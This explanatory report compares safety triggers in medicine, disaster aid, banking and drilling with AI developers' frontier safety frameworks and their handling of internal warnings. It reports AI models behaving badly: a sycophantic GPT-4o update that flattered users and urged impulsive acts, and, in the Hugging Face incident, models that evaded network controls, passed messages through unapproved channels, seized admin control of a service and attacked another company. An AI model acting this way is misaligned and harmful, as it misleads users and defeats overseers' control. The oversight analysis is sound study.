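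Several statisticians objected to this comparison. Goodman, Berry and Wittes (2010) argued in a letter that trials stop early because their results are large, so separating them from the rest guarantees a difference. They said the best estimate averages all the trials, including those that stopped early. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied that comparing the early stoppers with such an average gave a ratio of 0.85, so the exaggeration was smaller but remained. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that the exaggeration exists and noted that researchers can correct for it statistically. They argued that a committee should not keep giving people a placebo to measure a lifesaving drug more precisely. This argument is persuasive when lives depend on the drug, but less so when good alternatives exist or the long-term harms are unknown.

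Having a rule also doesn't ensure that people use it. Liu and Garrison cite a review by Montori and colleagues (2005), *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, which covered 143 trials. Of these, 28 had not applied a stricter standard to their interim results, and another 28 either did not describe how they monitored the data or did not state a standard set in advance. The review advised doctors to view trials stopped early for benefit with skepticism.

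The same exaggeration affects any trigger based on a noisy measure. If seepage at the dam varies from day to day, the first reading above 50 liters a minute will probably be a little high by chance, and the next is likely to be lower. An owner who wants to keep the reservoir full could cite the second reading as proof that the danger has passed. The agreement should state how many high readings trigger the response and whether a later, lower reading can cancel it.

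### Aid that follows a forecast

Humanitarian aid usually arrives after a disaster and a formal appeal for money. Poole, who works on disaster finance, says this response is often slow, inadequate and open to political influence. An alternative is to agree in advance on a forecast that will release the money. In 2020 the United Nations tried this along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, with money from its emergency fund already set aside. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, describe how it worked.

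1. On July 4 forecasters put the chance of a flow seen about once in five years, lasting three days, above 50 percent. This readiness trigger used forecasts with a lead time of ten days. The World Food Programme (WFP), a UN agency, began phoning poor households on existing lists to check their details.
2. On July 11 the second trigger was reached, when a five-day forecast put the river more than 0.85 meters above the government's danger level. The WFP was then committed to paying.
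3. On July 14 it sent more than half of the payments by mobile phone. The forecast peak at the main gauge was July 17, although water in many villages peaked later.

The 23,434 households each received 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* reports that the money arrived 100 days earlier than in the 2019 floods. Nobody had to judge in July whether the situation was serious enough to act, and the forecasters gained nothing by exaggerating or playing down the flood. The readiness trigger also allowed a week for checking names, which is slow, and little would be lost if the flood did not come.

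Pople and colleagues surveyed about 9,000 households to see whether the money helped. Of the households that received it, 84 percent said their children had eaten three meals the day before, compared with 80 percent of those that did not. Recipients were also more likely to have moved their livestock to safety. In a smaller survey five months after the payments, 29 percent of households without the money recalled an adult going a whole day without eating during the flood. Recipients were 62 percent less likely to report this.

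The study wasn't randomized, and its comparison households were on the same lists but lacked a working account with the one mobile money company that the WFP used. Recipients had slightly more schooling, although the gains in welfare were similar among people with no schooling. Because the comparison households received no money, the study can't show how much of the benefit came from paying early.

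Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, randomly assigned 438 villages in Bangladesh and Nepal to receive the same sum either within days of a flood's peak or later, in most cases by a month or more. A few weeks after the flood, households that had already been paid scored 2.4 percent higher on a measure of diet and reported less depression. Once the others had received their money, the two groups were about equally well off. Early payment therefore spared people some hardship, though the gains were modest. In a randomized study in northeast Nigeria, the International Rescue Committee found that households paid before a flood prepared more for it than those paid afterward. Christian and colleagues also cite an earlier study of drought in Niger with similar results.

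None of this shows whether the triggers release money at the right times. In both groups of the two-country experiment, the recipients had been selected before the flood, so the researchers could not compare a forecast's mistakes with those of aid workers who wait to see the damage. But false alarms do less harm here than at the dam, because poor families benefit from cash even if the river stays low. If a payment of $53 does $80 worth of good before a flood and $45 worth when no flood comes, paying is worthwhile when the chance of a flood is above 23 percent. If the money did no good without a flood, the chance would have to be above 66 percent. An organization can therefore act on much weaker evidence if it chooses a response that is useful even if the warning is wrong.

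### Whether independent risk managers make a difference

A bank also needs people who will enforce its limits when traders want to exceed them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined whether such people made a difference in the financial crisis. They used public filings to build an index for 74 large American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its five best-paid executives and had a salary closer to the chief executive's, and if the directors who oversaw risk had banking experience and met often.

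Banks that scored higher in 2006 held fewer of the risky mortgage securities that caused the crisis, and a smaller share of their loans went bad in 2007 and 2008. Between 2000 and 2008, an increase of one standard deviation in a bank's score was associated with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in its tail risk (how far its shares drop on the stock market's worst days). The version published in 2013, also titled *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, extends the period to 1995–2010 and again finds lower tail risk at banks with higher scores.

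A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well, without the officer being the cause. Ellul and Yerramilli call this the risk-culture explanation. To address it, they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any difference that stays constant, and used a bank's earlier history to help separate cause from effect. The relationship remained. But neither method fully rules out the possibility that a new chief executive made a bank more cautious and promoted the risk officer in the same year. The bias could also run the other way if banks that expect trouble hire stronger risk managers.

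Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, found that setting up a board risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. The findings are compatible, because the index measures pay and status as well as formal structure. Together they suggest that creating a risk committee is not enough, and that the people responsible for risk may need the standing to refuse a colleague. It is uncertain whether simply raising its risk officer's pay would make a bank safer.

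### Deepwater Horizon and the right to stop work

Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had the right to stop any job they thought was unsafe. On the evening of April 20, 2010, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They released the pressure inside the well and watched whether it built up again, which would suggest a leak. The pressure in the drill pipe kept returning, finally reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch. One explanation on the rig was that heavy fluid was pressing down on a rubber seal. The crew then checked a second, smaller pipe, saw nothing flowing from it and accepted the test as a success. The well blew out less than two hours later.

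The right to stop work did not help because someone first had to decide that the explanation was wrong and say so. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that neither BP, which was in charge of the well, nor Transocean, which owned the rig, had a procedure for running or interpreting the test. The commission also cited a survey from a few weeks before the disaster, in which 46 percent of the crew members questioned felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions.

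Suppose the companies had agreed beforehand that any renewed pressure in the drill pipe meant a failed test, and that the crew would then refill the well with heavy fluid until engineers on shore had explained the reading. The crew would have had to justify continuing, and nobody would have needed the courage to object. The crew might still have persuaded themselves and the engineers that the reading was false, but that would have taken longer and involved people who were not waiting to finish the job.

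### How triggers fail

| Failure | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The measure moves too late | Bank capital, which was often still adequate when loans were already going bad | People learn of the trouble by other means long before the trigger, or readings jump past several levels at once |
| People game the measure | Silicon Valley Bank's new assumption about deposits | The reading improves although the hazard hasn't changed, often just after a change of method |
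| The threshold moves as readings approach it | The damage to O-rings that NASA and Thiokol were willing to accept | Each new limit is just above the latest reading |
| The wording is vague | The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon, which had no agreed standard for failure | Competent people look at the same reading and disagree about whether it counts |
| Overrides become routine | The launch constraint on the shuttle's joints, which Mulloy waived for every later flight | Waivers outnumber the times that anyone followed the trigger |

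Some of these signs also have innocent explanations. A bank may change its method because the old one was wrong, and engineers who have studied a joint for years should know more about its limits than they did at the start. Timing helps to show whether a change is innocent. A proposal to loosen a limit deserves much more suspicion when a reading is close to that limit than when nothing depends on it.

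Fixing one problem with a trigger can cause another. If bank regulators replaced capital levels with an earlier sign of trouble, they would have more false alarms, and bankers would press for exemptions, which could make overrides routine. Precise wording makes a trigger easier to game, because people know exactly which number to stay below. Vague wording is hardest to avoid when no instrument can measure whether a threshold has been crossed, as with AI developers' capability thresholds.

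Routine overrides are also the easiest failure to defend, because usually nothing goes wrong. At the dam company whose warnings were right 1 time in 12, a director who ignored ten warnings in a row would have a 42 percent chance of seeing no dam fail. That record would look to the director like proof that the trigger was too sensitive, even though every warning was worth acting on.

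## What AI developers have promised to do when a model crosses a threshold

Like the owner of the dam, an AI developer writing a safety framework has to decide what to measure, who measures it, what response the measurement triggers, and who can override that response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its choices. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying its thresholds in September 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

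### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, including research on the model itself. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes a known danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice produce a known pathogen, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented danger. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

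Anthropic has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage the work of people who rely on them, and the fourth covers AI that can take over or dramatically speed up research.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests? | Its own staff, sometimes with outside testers | Its own experts, who also draft a "Risk Report" |
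| Who judges whether a model has reached a threshold? | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who decides what to do? | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names | The same two people |
| What happens by default? | High: no release until safeguards are sufficient. Critical: "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards | Existing protections stay in place and the company explains its reasoning. It promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
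| Who can override? | The chief executive can reject the group's advice, and the board can reverse the chief executive | The two executives can go ahead, but need the approval of the board and a separate trust if their case relies heavily on comparison with rivals |
| Who outside is told? | The public, when a model comes out | The public, every three to six months, and in some cases an outside reviewer |

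At both companies, employees who think a model has crossed a threshold have to convince people who are also responsible for the release date. Thiokol's managers faced the same conflict between safety and schedule the night before Challenger's launch. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but that is of little use unless the board reviews the decision before the release.

Anthropic divides the decision between two people, which should make it harder for either to approve a model without proper scrutiny. But its policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The Responsible Scaling Officer also has a lot of responsibility for one employee, since the same person interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports that the company has broken it. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects members of Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company.

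The larger difference is what happens by default when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic must publicly explain the risks and why the benefits justify them, but it does not have to pause. Its policy also lists stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It describes the planned safety improvements in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments.

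Google DeepMind's approach is closer to OpenAI's. Under its framework, revised in September 2025, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" can go on general release only after an internal governance body accepts a written argument that the company has reduced the risk enough.

### What "halt" meant for Astra

OpenAI's promise at the Critical level is the clearest pledge to stop in either document, but the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed when OpenAI published the framework, so the company would have to write one when it needed it.

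OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI then paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It did not wait for proof that the model was dangerous, which put the burden on showing that the model was safe, as an engineer would want. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI's framework required the slowdown.

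OpenAI was dealing with a second incident at the same time. During a test, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold and restarted on August 28.

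On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so, and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI launched the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, and published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the launch.

Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout, so OpenAI did not fully halt work. The wording of its commitment allowed this, because work could continue if it met controls that OpenAI had specified and considered strict enough. The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the standard when it already had a model that needed to meet it, and then judged for itself whether the model did.

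Even so, the pledge held up a significant share of OpenAI's Astra work, which was still waiting for more secure systems in mid-August. It also led to new monitoring that, by the company's estimate, used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

The evidence for release shows how much room the framework leaves for judgment. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defenses, such as automated filters, were left to catch the rest. In another test, researchers gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, although a model that recognizes a test may behave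 better in it. But the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and gives no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 85 percent would also have been enough.

In August, OpenAI made a firmer rule for its monitoring. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule has a trigger, a deadline and a default, and anyone who wants to continue has to show that nothing is wrong. It covers what a model is doing at that moment, but decisions to build or release a more capable model still have no such deadline or default.

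Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI now considers the framework a poor fit for the systems it is building. The company has promised a revision that brings its newer safeguards together.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Both companies have reserved the right to do less if a rival is less careful. OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, lets it "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), a news report, attributed the change to growing pressure on developers to release models quickly.

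To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has really done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. These conditions prevent a silent retreat but not a gradual one, because two companies that each stay slightly more careful than the least careful developer could both end up far less careful than when they started.

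Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organization, the first version had committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

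Suppose, for illustration, that four developers are about to release similar models, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 7.8 percent. If one developer holds its model back and the others release theirs as planned, the chance falls to 5.9 percent, a reduction of about a quarter. The pause would make the world less safe only if it raised each of the other three developers' chance of causing a catastrophe from 2 percent to more than about 2.7 percent.

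That could happen if the careful developer's research and example made its rivals about a quarter safer than they would otherwise be, but Anthropic has not published an estimate. The argument is strongest for a pause long enough for a developer to lose its place among the leaders, and weak for a pause of a few weeks. All four developers could also reason this way and release their models, even though each would prefer that they all wait. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, which is why it wants governments or other outside bodies to judge every developer's case for safety.

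The current policy keeps two promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated research.

1. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
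2. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

Suppose instead that one rival is two months behind and has published little about its safeguards. The first promise doesn't apply because the rival is close, and the second doesn't apply because Anthropic lacks evidence about the rival's protections. This is probably the most common situation in a competitive industry. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. Both promises take effect only with good evidence, so Anthropic can carry on when it is uncertain.

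However, the new policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the case for going ahead. This makes the competitor argument harder to use than any other, but only if the two executives admit that they are relying on it.

Other developers' rules also depend on what competitors do, though less visibly. Google DeepMind noted in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other companies adopted them. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop development at its critical level, but a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that definition, a rival's reckless release can move a model below the threshold without any change to the model itself.

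### What has become looser or tighter since 2025

| Date | Change | Company's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped setting thresholds for a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, and made this a subject for research | Its account of how this would cause harm was not mature enough | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer required its "ASL-3" security standard to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | The dangers that the standard addresses did not depend much on theft by insiders | Looser |
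| February 2026 | Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with the competitor-dependent promises | A pause by one developer might leave the world less safe | Looser |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None given in its summary of the change | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research | The old wording could count steady progress as a dangerous acceleration | Looser |
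| August 2026 | OpenAI required monitoring for all use of Astra with tools, and adopted the 30-minute rule | Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face breach | Tighter |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard to a model. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, even though the timing looks suspicious. It was mainly worried that many people would defeat a model's safeguards and get weapons advice from it, and theft by an employee would add little to that danger.

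An example in Anthropic's policy helps explain the July 2026 change. In it, AI's "effective" computing power, which combines more hardware with better methods, grows ninefold in a normal year. Doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth, or two years' progress in one. If growth would have slowed to threefold without AI's help, and AI brings it back to ninefold, then AI has doubled the speed of research. But the threshold has not been crossed, because overall progress is no faster than before.

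Anthropic reasons that steady progress gives no particular grounds to expect a runaway acceleration. It may be right, but the new rule gives less notice. If whatever was slowing human research eased, progress could speed up quickly in a company that already depended on AI for half of it. A second test, whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, might catch this case, but only late.

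The company was already having trouble with its older research threshold. In a post from February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that it was getting harder to rule out a crossing with confidence and that doing so relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy. The timing does not prove that the company was escaping its own rule, since a rewrite of that size takes months and the reason it gave concerns competitors. Still, its difficulty with the older threshold shows why a promise is hard to keep when it depends on a threshold that can't be measured.

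Anthropic has since been more cautious than its written policy requires. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how well the model follows human intentions and values. Amodei described the delay as a precaution that no incident had triggered, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, which suggests that investors do not always punish a delay, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

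No rule required Anthropic to delay or would have stopped it from resuming after a week. A voluntary delay depends on who is in charge and how they see the competition at the time. Anthropic plans something more formal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a policy on the speed of development.

### Scoring the frameworks

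The largest attempt to compare these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who have worked for SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management. They drew 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored 12 companies' frameworks on each. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the supporting passage, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

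Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most of them could improve a great deal by copying one another.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, who checks | 20% | 75% |
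| Safeguards and other treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the widest gap, perhaps because it is the part companies can borrow from older industries. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

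Stelling and colleagues also found that the frameworks often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a stated limit, a decision-maker applying a go/no-go rule can always judge the current risk acceptable.

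The benchmark comes from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also an author of the study. Someone who thinks aviation is a poor model for a technology changing this fast would choose different criteria. The scores also involve judgment, and they depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is.

A bigger limitation is that the study scored documents, not conduct, so a company that ignores an excellent rule could outscore a cautious company that wrote almost nothing. In the Astra case, for example, a reader of OpenAI's framework in 2025 could have found the words "halt further development" but could not have predicted which work would stop, or for how long. The study is still useful for finding what is missing, because an outsider cannot hold a company to a promise it never made. The study predates Anthropic's rewrite, which removed the old promise to pause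 but added outside reviews, so the 34 percent does not describe the policy now in force.

### What the law adds

Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, and GovAI notes that they became a foundation for laws in the European Union, California and New York. The laws mostly require a developer to have a framework, publish or file it, and report serious incidents. They include much less about when it must stop.

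| Law | Framework | Deadline for reporting an incident | Duty to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Developers who sign the code give their framework to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish one and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | None beyond what the developer's own framework contains |
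| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers must publish one | 72 hours | None beyond what the developer's own framework contains |

The European rules come closest to a duty to stop. A company that signs the code must state in advance how much risk it will accept and may not continue above that level. But the company chooses the level, much as Silicon Valley Bank's board chose its own limit on interest-rate risk. The Commission can withdraw a model regardless of the company's judgment, though it would have to know enough about the model to do so.

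In California, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A court could examine whether a company kept a promise to halt development, but a promise to consider halting is nearly impossible to break, so the penalty gives companies a reason to promise less. Even the maximum fine is small, at a tenth of what it cost the invented dam company to lower a single reservoir.

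The law requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer can still weaken its promises, but others can see the change and criticize the reasons for it.

Companies have also begun to separate their legal documents from their voluntary ones. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover its legal duties in California and Europe, but its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise handles some legal requirements in separate documents. This separation is sensible, but no court has settled whether a regulator could enforce a pledge that appears only in the voluntary document.

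In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have gone further than California's law by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Amodei now wants Congress to impose limits of that kind. The proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) include compulsory risk assessments, outside auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits on using AI to build better AI. According to Nolan, one such limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. A fixed wait is crude, but it requires agreement only that a model is significantly more powerful than the last one,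 whereas a capability threshold requires agreement on what the model can do.

### Protection for staff who raise concerns

These rules depend partly on employees being able to report safely that a company has missed or redefined a threshold. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and choose among recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The company promises to investigate, to update the board every quarter, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI also has a policy for raising concerns about its framework.

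Anthropic's channel is for reports that the company has broken its policy, not for warnings that a model is dangerous. Because the policy now requires few pauses, an employee could believe that a release would be disastrous and have no breach to report. The employee could still object, since the company shares Risk Reports with its staff and asks for internal criticism before the two executives decide. But an objection has fewer formal consequences than a breach report, because nobody has to investigate it.

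California's law fills this gap for some employees. A developer may not punish an employee for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has followed its framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and inform their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

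Those monthly updates would have helped Kenneth Williams, who never heard that two analysts had closed his memo about flight schools. But the provision protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed something alarming, as V. did in Israel's eavesdropping unit, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The EU also extends its general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the AI Act. Both sets of rules are designed mainly for reports of lawbreaking, but a developer can train a dangerous model without breaking any law.

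## How warnings inside AI companies have fared

A safety framework states what a developer has promised to do about a dangerous model, but not what happens when an employee notices a problem with one. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 help show what happens then. In each, a concern had to pass through the same five steps as the engineer's at the dam: report, escalation, belief, cost and action.

Most of the evidence on these cases comes from the companies themselves, which usually described them after something had gone publicly wrong or when the outcome reflected well on the company. The cases therefore can't show how often AI developers listen to their staff.

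### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it on April 28.

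Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some disliked the change in tone, and some said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

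These comments passed the first two steps, because the testers reported them and the company considered holding the update back in response. They failed at the third step because the people deciding trusted the good results from the automated tests and the A/B test more than the testers, who had only an impression. OpenAI went ahead with the update, a decision it has since called "the wrong call."

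The testers' description, "slightly off," was not strictly a warning because it didn't identify a harm. A company that delayed every update somebody found slightly off might never release one. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it doesn't say in its account whether testers had made similar remarks about updates that turned out well. Hindsight may therefore make these remarks look more telling than they were.

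A better criticism is that the A/B test was poor evidence that the update was safe. People often enjoy flattery, so users would probably have liked the update whether it was good or just flattering. Suppose that 10 percent of updates are badly sycophantic, and that users like 80 percent of the sycophantic updates and 70 percent of the others. A good A/B result then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10 percent to about 11 percent. Suppose also that testers say something feels off about half of the sycophantic updates and a tenth of the others. If they say this about an update that also did well in the A/B test, the chance rises to about 39 percent. The figures are invented, but they show how a vague remark from testers can be better evidence of sycophancy than a precise measurement of what users like.

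OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It could have asked the testers what bothered them and written some questions to check for it, which would have been a much smaller step than abandoning the update.

The company could also undo its mistake. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and, starting Monday, restored the old version over about 24 hours. This made the launch much less risky than a space shuttle launch, although nobody could undo any impulsive decisions users had made over the weekend.

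Afterward OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B results look good. That gives testers' objections more weight than they had in April. But OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, so no level of objection automatically blocks a launch.

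### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had noticed related behavior three times in the six weeks before. The company described these occasions on August 26 in a technical report and in a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

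| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw a model exchanging messages through a channel that nobody had approved, and cases of internet access that the company had not allowed | OpenAI's accounts mention no response |
| June 27 | A security tool reported suspicious network activity, which staff traced to models using such a channel during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
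| July 5 | An internal service had failed, and staff found that models had gained administrator-level control of it | They took the service offline, canceled the models' access and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual activity | Staff investigated, stopped the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The May observation stopped at the first or second step. OpenAI has described what the team saw but not whom it told. If the team did report it, the report did not reach the leaders handling the July 5 incident, who OpenAI says were unaware of the message channel and its significance. The team may have thought the behavior was routine. AI models in training often find unintended ways to score well, which is called reward hacking, and most of these are simple shortcuts. People who see such shortcuts every week could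 easily assume a new one is no different.

The June 27 alert got further. The on-call staff believed it because they had traced the activity to the models, but they did not think it was serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI has not explained their reasoning. The test required models to attack software, so a report of an apparent attack may not have seemed alarming, much as Israeli analysts in 1973 could explain troop movements as an exercise. But the test did not explain why models that were supposed to work separately were passing messages to each other.

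Stopping would probably have caused only a short delay, since OpenAI lost about two days when it did interrupt the tests in July. Suppose a pause of that length cost $2 million, a break-in at another company would cost $100 million, and a pause had an even chance of preventing it. Pausing would then be worthwhile if the chance of a break-in was above 4 percent. In late June, however, few people would have put it that high, because nothing like it had happened before. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) launching an attack that nobody had authorized.

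The leaders who responded on July 5 acted quickly. They treated the problem as a software flaw, fixed it and told the company that made the software. That was a reasonable response to the hazard they could see. But they didn't know that models had been cooperating, or what this implied, so they had less reason to ask whether the models would look for another way out. The models were back on the internet by July 8, the day after the tests resumed.

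As with Columbia's damaged wing, staff in several parts of the organization were concerned about the same problem, but the people in charge learned of only part of it. One team knew about the internet access, the on-call staff knew about the messages, and the leaders knew about the damage to the service. Together, these facts would have given the leaders a much stronger reason to keep the tests closed.

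Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found the connection one day after the July 19 alert and announced it publicly the day after that. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI took these steps within days once the evidence was clear, after weeks in which earlier signs had produced no result.

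### Whether anyone gave a warning

Staff at OpenAI had noticed a hazard, but no public record shows that anyone there predicted a break-in at another company. Nobody seems to have concluded from the hazard that a specific harm was likely unless the tests stopped, so there may have been no warning, in the strict sense, for the leaders to ignore.

OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much this was a mistake. In the technical report, the company writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the summary, it admits fault, writing that they "should have" and that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

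The evidence about the missed signs comes from OpenAI alone, and outsiders have not been able to check it. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organization, to investigate the models' behavior, and gave them about 1,300 records of what the models had done. But *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The missed signs all came earlier, and OpenAI was still reviewing its own conduct.

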